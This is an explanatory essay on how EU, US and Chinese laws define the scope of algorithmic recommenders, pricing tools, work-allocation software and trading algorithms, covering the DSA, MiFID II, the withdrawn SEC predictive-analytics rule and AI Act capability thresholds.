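The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, covers online services that carry other people's content. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces the law's definition of a recommender system: "a fully or partially automated system" that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to people or to prioritize it. The definition doesn't require the system to learn or infer, so both a feed that sorts posts by date and a neural network with billions of parameters seem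 to qualify.

The text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommender system and why. For every ad, they must tell the viewer who paid for it and the main parameters used to decide who sees it. They can't target ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or by profiling anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor.

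The notice on an ad reveals little about the optimizer behind it. For the phone-case ad that won the invented auction described earlier, the notice might list the viewer's age, city and interest in phones, but it probably wouldn't have to include the predicted purchase rate that decided the auction.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have heavier duties. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the systemic risks of their service, including effects on elections, minors, mental health and non-discrimination. The assessment must consider their recommender systems and the systems that select ads, and they must then take reasonable measures against the risks. Article 38 also requires them to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog,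 2023).

These duties fill two gaps in the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list doesn't include housing ads, but a very large platform that delivers them unevenly by ethnicity must assess the discrimination risk under the DSA. The assessment covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so a platform can't defend a harmful ranking by saying it only intended to increase engagement.

The DSA's weakness is that it sets no target. Meta's US settlement set one for housing ads, and an outside reviewer could check whether the company met it. Under the DSA, a platform writes its own assessment and chooses its own remedies, and a regulator who disagrees must show that they were inadequate.

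### The case against TikTok's feed

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The decision concerned X's paid verification badges, its ad archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data, and did not involve ranking.

In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It said endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called this account "categorically false". In July, the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, which could cost Meta up to $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). Most of the features at issue were interface elements such as autoplay and notifications, but MediaPost's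 *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) also lists personalized recommendation algorithms.

The case most relevant to optimizers came on November 6, when the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender itself and its "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Someone who lingers on a video about loneliness gets more of them, and the Commission argues that endless repetition of such material can do harm. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

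TikTok's own risk assessments had mentioned some of the problems, but the Commission says the company didn't analyze them properly or take adequate precautions. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that these are separate breaches of the duty to assess risks and the duty to reduce them, and that the reasoning has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

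The Commission has a much easier case to make here than under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly, not that the feed changed what anyone wanted or that a particular teenager suffered significant harm as a result. No experiment on a deployed recommender has shown that the feed changes what people want. These findings are preliminary, so they don't yet oblige TikTok or Meta to change their ranking.

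Campaigners can also go to court themselves. In October 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, won an Amsterdam court order requiring Meta to respect users' choice of a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to the profiled version when they reopened the app. This kind of breach is fairly easy to prove because anyone with an account can reproduce it.

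The DSA still leaves much uncovered. A smaller platform has to explain its recommender but doesn't have to assess systemic risks. A retailer that ranks only its own products isn't an online platform under the Act, and neither is a gas station or an employer.

### Two proposals on addictive design

The European Commission has proposed two laws that would go further. The KIDS Act, from September 2026, would cover children. The Digital Fairness Act, announced on November 11 in the Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), would cover consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

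Article 9 of the KIDS Act proposal would prohibit social media and video platforms from operating in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Because "likely" is enough, an optimizer could breach the rule even if nobody planned the result. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the proposal also has rules for recommender systems, and that platforms would have to apply the protections to every user by default unless they have established that the user is over 18.

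Adults would get much less protection. For features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks that reward daily use, Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act mostly requires companies to provide an off switch, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered making companies turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in.

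An off switch also seems a weak remedy for a problem that starts in the ranking. Someone who turns off autoplay may still see a list of videos that a model picked to keep them watching. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that addictive patterns predictably come from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies will keep finding new addictive features.

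Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, online and offline. It would therefore apply to retailers and apps that the DSA doesn't cover, and it would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

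The proposal's biggest problem for learned optimizers is that its restriction on profiled ads depends on what the company knows. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the restriction applies if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and traders don't have to collect more data to find out. But a model can respond to signs of youth or financial trouble without anyone at the company labeling a person as young or poor, as when an ad ranker learns to show loan ads to people who have just missed a bill payment. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which would have fit that case well, but the proposal leaves it out.

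Neither proposal is law. Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it, and it would not apply until a year after entering into force.

### Rides and deliveries

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that organize individuals' paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. It covers systems that make or support decisions with a significant effect on workers, including who gets which job and how much it pays, whether the system uses a handwritten formula or a neural network.

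A platform has to tell workers which decisions its systems make and what the main parameters are. It must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years, with worker representatives involved. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform can't process data about their emotional state or private conversations.

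The directive covers both assigning jobs by proximity and assigning them by behavior, because both determine who works. It therefore avoids the AI Act's awkward distinction between the two.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it has no real enforcement record. An older Italian case is a good example of what it might cover. Deliveroo let its couriers book the coming week's shifts in three waves, on Mondays at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. Couriers with the best scores went first, and the good hours had often gone by the last wave. A courier's score fell if they missed a booked shift or canceled late.

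In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system was discriminatory, because it treated someone who was ill or on strike the same as someone who just didn't turn up. The company had already dropped the system. The court relied on ordinary anti-discrimination law and did not need to decide whether the software was AI.

The directive doesn't cover a supermarket that ranks its cashiers in the same way, because the supermarket doesn't organize their work at the request of individual customers. Its cashiers have to rely on general employment and data protection law and, from December 2027, on the AI Act if their scheduler counts as an AI system. The harm is nearly identical, so this is a gap in the directive.

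### China's registry

China has the broadest law of this type. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 1, 2022, list five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, push personalized content, rank and select, search and filter, and dispatch or make decisions. The same rules therefore cover algorithms that choose posts for a social feed and those that assign couriers for a food-delivery app, as long as they provide information to users of an internet service.

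Several of the duties address problems that Western countries cover in separate statutes. A provider must let people turn off personalized recommendations. It can't use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and it can't charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. A platform that dispatches workers must improve how its algorithms assign orders and set pay, hours and penalties.

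Some providers also have to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator:

1. A provider must file within ten working days of launch if its service can shape public opinion or mobilize people.
2. It submits the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment and a text for the public.
3. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number.
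4. The provider displays the number on its site or app, and reports changes to the filed information within ten working days.

The regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, with entries from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan's inclusion suggests that the regulator reads the filing condition broadly, because assigning orders to couriers has little obvious connection with public opinion. The public entries briefly describe what each algorithm does and roughly how. They don't show how much weight an app gives to speed compared with a courier's safety, and companies submit their self-assessments only to the regulator.

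Outsiders can't easily tell what the registry has achieved, because they have no measurements from before and after. The best evidence is probably a campaign that the regulator and other agencies ran from November 2024 to February 2025. They told platforms to deal with repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, delivery deadlines that push couriers to take risks, and prices that differ by customer. The 2022 provisions already covered all of these problems, so the authorities evidently thought more than two years of filing hadn't solved them.

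The campaign seems to have had some effect. Meituan promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. But the company was also under heavy public criticism, and the registry may have contributed only a list of contacts. The fines in the provisions can't have been the reason, because they are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

The provisions also have a political aim that a democracy wouldn't want to copy. Providers must promote "mainstream values", and filing depends on influence over the public rather than risk to customers or workers. A registry could work without that aim, but most of what is known about this one comes from a system that also uses it for political control.

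### Feeds for children in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, define a feed as "addictive" if it selects or prioritizes posts from other users based on information associated with the viewer or their device. Even a ten-line script that puts cat videos first for anyone who once liked one would meet this definition. There are exceptions, for instance for search results and for accounts that the viewer chose to follow, so a chronological list of posts from friends would not be covered.

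Platforms need a parent's consent before they show such a feed to a minor. New York's rule takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the regulations she proposed in September 2025. California's law currently applies when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, it will require consent unless the platform has reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

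The main threat to these laws is the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of its feed as a form of expression, but it left open the status of algorithms that respond only to what users do online, a description that fits engagement optimizers fairly well. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the feed rule as a whole, but it blocked a rule about hiding like counts. Individual platforms can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to their feeds, and Meta, Google and TikTok filed such cases that November.

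Even if the laws survive, they do not cover adults' feeds. They probably do not cover most ad ranking either, because they focus on content that users generate or share.

### Prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers prices that an algorithm sets using a consumer's personal data. The law defines an algorithm as essentially any computational process that follows a set of rules. With some exceptions, a seller must display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the sentence was misleading and that the state couldn't force shops to display it. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

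Similarly, the EU already requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also ban traders from using profiling to set prices "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" if they know with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require clearer information on dynamic pricing for cultural and sporting events.

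California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts the use of a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. New York has a narrower law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, sued the state in November 2025 to overturn that law.

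These laws cover quite different practices:

| Practice | New York disclosure law | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | California's AB 325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grocery app gives shoppers random test prices, without using personal data | No | No | No |
| The app raises a price because this shopper rarely compares prices | Yes, with a label | Only if the shopper is known to be a minor or vulnerable, and harm is likely | No |
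| Two rival gas stations use one vendor's software, which relies on each other's prices | No | No | Yes, if they agreed to it or one was coerced |
| Two rivals' separate programs each learn not to undercut the other | No | No | No |

Calvano and colleagues' simulations produced the outcome in the last row. Laws about personal data don't apply because the software uses none, and laws about coordination apply only when people coordinate. The German gas stations that Assad and colleagues studied could be in either of the last two rows.

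Regulators have more success when software pools rivals' private data. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed an antitrust settlement that would stop RealPage from training its models on competitors' non-public data less than a year old. As with Meta's housing ads, a very old statute led to detailed rules about what data a particular model may be trained on.

### How California left out advertising

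California's privacy agency regulates automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules apply when a business uses it to make a "significant decision" about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. From January 1, 2027, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out.

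The shift scheduler fits the rules well because they explicitly cover the allocation of work and pay. But they apply only to software that substantially replaces a human, so an employer can easily avoid them by having a manager who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Even when the rules apply, the employer can refuse to let workers opt out if the scheduler works as intended and doesn't discriminate. Under the EU's AI Act, a manager's approval wouldn't exempt the scheduler.

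The draft rules that the agency released for comment in November 2024 covered "extensive profiling", which included behavioral advertising even when a company relied only on data from its own site. Business groups objected to the cost and argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. Some state legislators agreed, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to stay within its mandate. Its board removed the advertising provisions in May. The final rules, which the state approved that September, specify that a significant decision does not include advertising to a consumer.

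California therefore treats hiring as a significant decision, but not the choice of who sees a job ad. The EU, by contrast, put targeted job ads on its high-risk list. Californians can still tell a company not to share their data for ads based on their activity across different businesses' sites. That right does little to limit a platform that ranks ads using people's activity on the platform itself, which is the source of much of a large social network's data.

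The agency could have kept the opt-out for ads for jobs, housing and credit, the three categories in which Meta had already agreed to correct its ad delivery. It had a reasonable case for leaving out ads for products such as shoes, because an opt-out for every ad would have burdened businesses heavily with little benefit to anyone.

### Is function a good way to set a law's scope?

Laws that define their scope by use have a strong record on the problems researchers have been able to measure. They cover skewed ads, hostile feeds and unfair shift rankings without anyone having to decide whether logistic regression "infers". Companies also can't avoid these laws by choosing simpler software, as they might under the AI Act. By Schuett's criteria, most of these definitions are precise and easy to understand. For example, a manager needs no technical knowledge to tell whether a program assigns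 deliveries.

The common objection that such laws arrive after the harm is broadly true. Deliveroo had stopped using its ranking by the time the court ruled, and the EU's first direct challenge to an engagement-based feed came long after such feeds had become normal. Lawmakers rarely list a use until somebody has complained about it. The DSA partly avoids this problem by requiring the largest platforms to look for foreseeable risks, including unlisted ones, before they launch major features. That only works if the platforms look thoroughly, which TikTok allegedly failed to do in the case against it.

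Another objection, that coverage depends on what a company says its system is for, applies to the AI Act, whose high-risk list relies heavily on declared purpose. The DSA and the Platform Work Directive depend instead on what the software does and whom it affects, which an inspector can check. Conditions about what a company knows, as in the Digital Fairness Act, are worse than either approach because a company can avoid meeting them by not finding out.

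The objection that seems hardest to answer is about divided responsibility. Consider one video feed on a very large platform in Europe:

| Issue | Law | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks from the ranking | Digital Services Act | European Commission |
| Manipulation by an AI system | AI Act | The Commission's AI Office |
| Use of viewing history | General Data Protection Regulation | National data protection authorities |
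| Compulsive use by minors | KIDS Act (proposed) | Authorities under the Digital Services Act |
| Off switches for adults | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Consumer authorities, and sometimes the Commission |

All five could involve the same model. If the platform retrains it to show teenagers less repetitive content, that may also change its predictions for adults and the data it needs. No single authority is responsible for the overall result. Galissaire notes that the KIDS Act proposal acknowledges the need for coordination, which is sensible, but the authorities would still have different powers and deadlines. The European Commission plans to examine how the AI Act works alongside the DSA and consumer law after it has some enforcement experience.

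Splitting oversight among several authorities does have advantages. A labor inspector is likely to understand a courier's working day better than an AI regulator would, and if one authority is slow or timid, another can act. Italy's courts dealt with Deliveroo's ranking years before the AI Act existed.

Laws that regulate specific functions also leave some systems uncovered. None of the laws described here meaningfully covers the warehouse robot planner or the bandwidth allocator, because neither shows people information, sets a consumer price or assigns work. That may be fine for the robot planner, as long as machinery law keeps people safe. The gap matters more for the allocator if emergency calls depend on it, though telecom law is a more natural place to address this than a law about feeds. The trading firm's model also falls outside all these laws, but financial regulators have been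 writing rules about the function it performs for more than a decade.

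## Which laws govern trading algorithms?

In the European Union, the main law on trading algorithms is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), adopted in 2014. It applies whenever a computer sets the terms of an order, whatever method the computer uses. The trading firm's forecasting and execution model is subject to few requirements under the AI Act but detailed ones under MiFID II. In the US, a rule for brokers applies to the orders such a model sends. Both sets of rules are meant to stop one firm's orders from getting out of control, and they do much less about harm that arises when several firms' models each behave normally.

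### Who sets the terms of an order?

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading where "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The definition appears in *Article 4 Definitions* from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Systems that only route orders to an exchange or process completed trades are excluded.

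Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of an order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national regulators, applies this rule even when a person approves every order, because the computer has still chosen the price or the quantity. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

The definition doesn't require a system to learn or infer. A script that sells 1,000 shares whenever the price falls 2% meets it, as does a neural network trained on 25,000 GPUs, so nobody has to decide whether a linear regression counts. A related EU regulation does mention optimization. The UK version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions in "any process to optimise order-execution". Optimization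 therefore brings a trading system under the rules, whereas the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat some optimization as a reason to exclude a system.

The trading firm's model decides what to buy, when, and how much, so it qualifies. It would still qualify if the firm used a vendor's software, because ESMA holds investment firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy or outsource. The duties also apply to exchange members that don't otherwise need authorization as investment firms.

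### Limits, tests and a kill switch

*Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, a section of MiFID II, sets out the basic duties. A firm's systems must be resilient, stay within suitable trading limits and not contribute to a disorderly market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, gives the details.

| Duty | What the firm must do |
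|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from live trading, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets |
| Cautious launch | Set limits beforehand on the number of instruments, orders and exchanges |
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages |
| Live monitoring | Have both the trader and an independent risk team watch for disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds |
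| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Surveillance | Scan all trading for signs of market manipulation |
| Yearly review | Validate the algorithms and test the systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
| Notice | Tell regulators that it trades algorithmically, and describe its strategies and controls if they ask |

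These controls work well against a runaway program. Suppose a bug makes an algorithm repeat the same purchase every tenth of a second. RTS 6 requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. With the throttle set at 50 repetitions, the buying would stop after five seconds.

A limit on order size can miss a mistake if it applies only after software has split the order. For example, a trader who means to sell €5 million of shares might type €500 million. If software splits the order into 1,000 pieces of €500,000, each piece falls below the firm's limit of €1 million per order. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to the pieces. It also expects "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own.

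Firms choose the numbers themselves, based on how much risk they are willing to take. After a 2022 flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms used pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". In July 2025 ESMA said it would publish guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* (2025). That guidance is in the February 2026 briefing.

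### The US rule for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead regulates access to the market. Its Rule 15c3-5, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers and dealers with "market access". According to Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, this depends mainly on being a member of an exchange or a subscriber to an alternative trading system. The rule therefore does not have to define an algorithm, and orders typed by hand must also pass through the broker's controls.

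The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers. Its *Market Access* explains that a broker must control its risks so that it doesn't endanger its own finances, other firms or the stability of the financial system. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, brokers test their controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them every year. FINRA also expects brokers to check for potentially manipulative trading patterns.

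If the trading firm in the example is a broker-dealer and exchange member, it has these duties directly. If it is a hedge fund that reaches the exchange through a broker, the broker has the duties and must apply its controls to the fund's orders. In both cases the rules cover the firm's model, but only at the point where its orders reach the market. A separate US rule requires people at brokerages to register if they design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies.

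### When every order looks normal

The pre-trade limits in RTS 6 stop a firm from sending orders that are too big, too frequent or too far from the market price. The simulated traders that Dou and colleagues studied made excess profits by trading less than competitive traders would. An algorithm that had learned this behavior would send smaller orders and might never trigger a limit.

Surveillance for manipulation probably wouldn't catch it either, because a cautious order doesn't mislead anyone. Algorithms that punish aggressive trading would leave more evidence, since they would all trade heavily for a while after an unusual price movement. But algorithms reacting normally to news could produce the same pattern.

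Under MiFID II, firms that use algorithms to make a market, by continuously offering both to buy and to sell, must do so for at least a specified share of trading hours, except in exceptional circumstances. This keeps them in the market, but it wouldn't stop their models from all learning to offer slightly worse prices.

A separate problem arises when different firms' models learn the same strategy. Suppose ten firms train on the same price history, and all ten models learn to sell after a particular pattern. Each firm caps its sales at €20 million a minute. When the pattern appears, €200 million of selling reaches the market in one minute, although no firm has exceeded its limit. Even a firm that tested its model carefully couldn't have included its rivals' models in the test, because they are secret. A kill switch cancels only one firm's orders, so the main protection would be a circuit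 breaker, which an exchange uses to halt trading.

Regulators are better placed to notice the overlap, because Article 17 lets them demand a description of any firm's strategies. But they would need to compare descriptions across firms, and two neural networks that sell at the same moment could be described quite differently. Asking firms to run their models on a common set of simulated crises would be more informative. RTS 6 requires each firm to test for stressed conditions but doesn't prescribe a shared scenario.

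### A forecast without an order

A model that never sends an order can fall outside the rules. In ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a short answer to a question about alerts, the regulator decided that software which only informs a trader of an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. Much depends on what happens after the forecast:

| What the model does | Algorithmic trading? | Tested under RTS 6? |
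|---|---|---|
| Tells a trader that a share looks cheap, and the trader decides the order's terms and places it by hand | No | No |
| Generates the full order, which a person then executes by hand | Yes, since it sets the parameters | Largely exempt |
| Passes its forecast to software that times and splits the order | Yes | Yes |

The exemption in the middle row comes from RTS 6, which applies most of its testing rules only to algorithms "leading to order execution". The Commission reasoned that testing should reflect an algorithm's potential effect on the market, which is limited when a person executes each order.

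That is sensible for a single desk, but less convincing if a vendor sells the same alerts to 200 funds and their traders all act on them within a few minutes. The traders would be slower than an automated system, but they could still push the price in one direction. ESMA still expects firms that don't trade algorithmically to guard against erroneous orders under the directive's general rules, but the orders in this example wouldn't be erroneous.

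The trading example is in the bottom row because its forecasts feed directly into execution. ESMA's briefing also includes machine-learning strategies that influence an order's parameters without taking part in execution, so a firm couldn't avoid the rules by putting the forecaster and the execution software in separate programs.

### ESMA on machine learning

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. In its briefing, it suggests that firms and regulators use two existing provisions, and it doesn't call for new rules. One is the yearly review, in which regulators should check how a firm has taken its use of AI into account. The other requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and makes the firm responsible for explaining how AI affects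 their decisions.

The briefing is most useful on retraining. The AI Act does not make clear when a system that keeps learning has changed enough to count as a new design. RTS 6 already requires firms to retest an algorithm after a substantial update, and ESMA suggests that they consider doing so whenever they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up. If nightly retraining made a model's average order 1% larger each time, the average order would double in 70 nights, but a firm that compared each version only with the previous one would see only a 1% increase each time.

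So existing law seems adequate for one firm's learned model, as long as the firm tests it honestly and regulators check. ESMA's two provisions help much less when models interact, because a firm can understand its own algorithm without knowing how its rivals' algorithms will respond.

### The SEC's attempt to regulate optimization

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that explicitly covered optimization. The rule concerned how brokers and investment advisers treat their customers, not the stability of markets. The commissioners approved the proposal three to two along party lines, according to ICI, a trade group for investment funds.

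The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) explains that a broker that earns a commission on each trade profits when customers trade more, whether or not they benefit. According to the National Law Review, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, asked whether an app that optimizes for the firm's interests contacts investors to help them or to increase the firm's revenue.

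Suppose a brokerage earns $1 per trade and trains a model to choose messages that lead to trades. A reminder to diversify produces one trade for every 100 customers who receive it, and an alert about a soaring stock produces eight. The model learns to send the alert, which earns $8 instead of $1, even if the customers who respond lose $5 each on average. Nobody at the brokerage has decided to harm them, but the SEC's concern still covered this case because it included firms that put their own interests first "intentionally or unintentionally".

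The proposal defined a "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm that used one in dealing with investors would have had to look and test for conflicts of interest, and to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', rather than just disclose them.

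Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected that it covered spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) quoted the SEC's own statement that a spreadsheet would count if it used past correlations between business cycles and market returns to optimize the mix of assets recommended to investors. William Birdthistle, the head of the SEC's investment management division, replied at the agency's hearing that he wanted to limit the rule to technology that forecasts and directs investing, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Proposes New Conflict of Interest Regime for Predictive Technology*. That limit might not exclude the spreadsheet, which arguably does both.

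The SEC argued more persuasively that firms with simple tools could take simpler steps, such as checking whether a spreadsheet gives any weight to the firm's revenue. It estimated that the work would initially take 25 hours for a firm with simple technology and 350 hours for one with complex technology, and half as long in later periods. Peirce doubted these figures, given how many procedures the rule required.

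The SEC accepted that when one factor among thousands in a complex model created a conflict of interest, the conflict might not be apparent without testing. It also accepted that a firm might not be able to comply if it couldn't identify all the conflicts in a "black box" model. Peirce asked how a firm could ever be confident that it had tested enough. She also argued that brokers and advisers already had duties to deal with such conflicts, and that the rule treated investors as unable to think for themselves.

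### Would a narrower definition have worked?

Even if the SEC had kept only the verb "optimizes for," the spreadsheet would still have qualified, because choosing the best mix of assets is optimization in the ordinary sense. Very simple software can perform that task.

Firms could also have easily avoided falling under a narrower definition. In the brokerage example, one model could only predict how many trades each message will produce, while a separate line of code sends the message with the highest prediction. Ad ranking already works this way, with learned predictions feeding an auction that engineers wrote. To cover such systems, lawmakers have to either include prediction, which brings in much ordinary software, or consider the whole pipeline.

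Other conditions narrowed the proposal's scope. It applied only if a firm used the technology in an "investor interaction", which included exercising discretion over an investor's account, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Algorithmic Allegiances*. NYU's *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts* explains that the rule for brokers protected only retail investors, while the rule for advisers was not limited to them.

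A firm that trades only its own money has no investor of this kind to interact with, so the rule would not have covered its model, however aggressively the model optimized. The rule might have covered an identical model if a hedge fund adviser used it to trade clients' money. The law firm Willkie gave a hedge fund adviser's algorithmic trading tools as an example of what the proposal could cover.

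Even then, the rule would have done little about learned collusion. It defined technology extremely broadly but dealt with only one kind of harm. If several funds' models all traded cautiously and made higher profits, the funds' investors would share in the gains. The losses would fall on the people on the other side of the trades, whom the proposal didn't protect.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to act in this area. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* notes that most observers had already doubted the new commissioners would adopt the proposals. The broad definition was easy for opponents to attack, but a proposal with a narrower one might well have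 been withdrawn too after the change of government. Brokers and advisers still have the older duties on conflicts of interest that Peirce considered sufficient, and these apply whether a person or a model selects the message.

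## Could the law be scoped by capability or by company instead?

The SEC's withdrawn proposal covered any technology that "optimizes for" an investment outcome, including spreadsheets. Lawmakers could instead base coverage on how capable a system is, or on which company develops it. Most people who propose this have general-purpose models in mind, so it isn't obvious how either approach would apply to an ad ranker or a trading model.

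### High-impact capabilities

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets a capability test for general-purpose models. A model with "high impact capabilities" is classified as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it meets the standard.

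The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It has to consider the seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024):

| Criterion | Large ad ranker | Trading model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Trillions, if lookup tables count | Unknown |
| Size or quality of the data | Years of clicks and purchases | Years of market prices |
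| Training computation | Possibly above 10²⁵ | Unknown |
| Types of input and output | Past behavior in, probabilities out | Prices in, forecasts and orders out |
| Test results, autonomy, tools | Scores ads without human approval | Places orders without human approval |
| Business users (10,000 in the EU create a presumption of high impact) | Many thousands, if advertisers count | Usually one firm |
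| Registered end users | Millions, if viewers count | Almost none |

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the Commission makes an overall assessment, so a model doesn't have to stand out on every criterion. The AI Act Service Desk, a Commission help service, says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would never assess a large ad ranker, even though one looks like quite a strong candidate on these criteria.

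Recital 98 in the Act's preamble might let a big ad ranker past that barrier. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the recital, under which models with at least a billion parameters "should be considered to display significant generality" if they learned from a lot of data by self-supervision at scale. Meta's GEM has billions of dense parameters, and predicting the next action in someone's history resembles self-supervision. The argument probably fails, because the Act's definition still requires competence at a wide range of distinct tasks and a recital can't override it.

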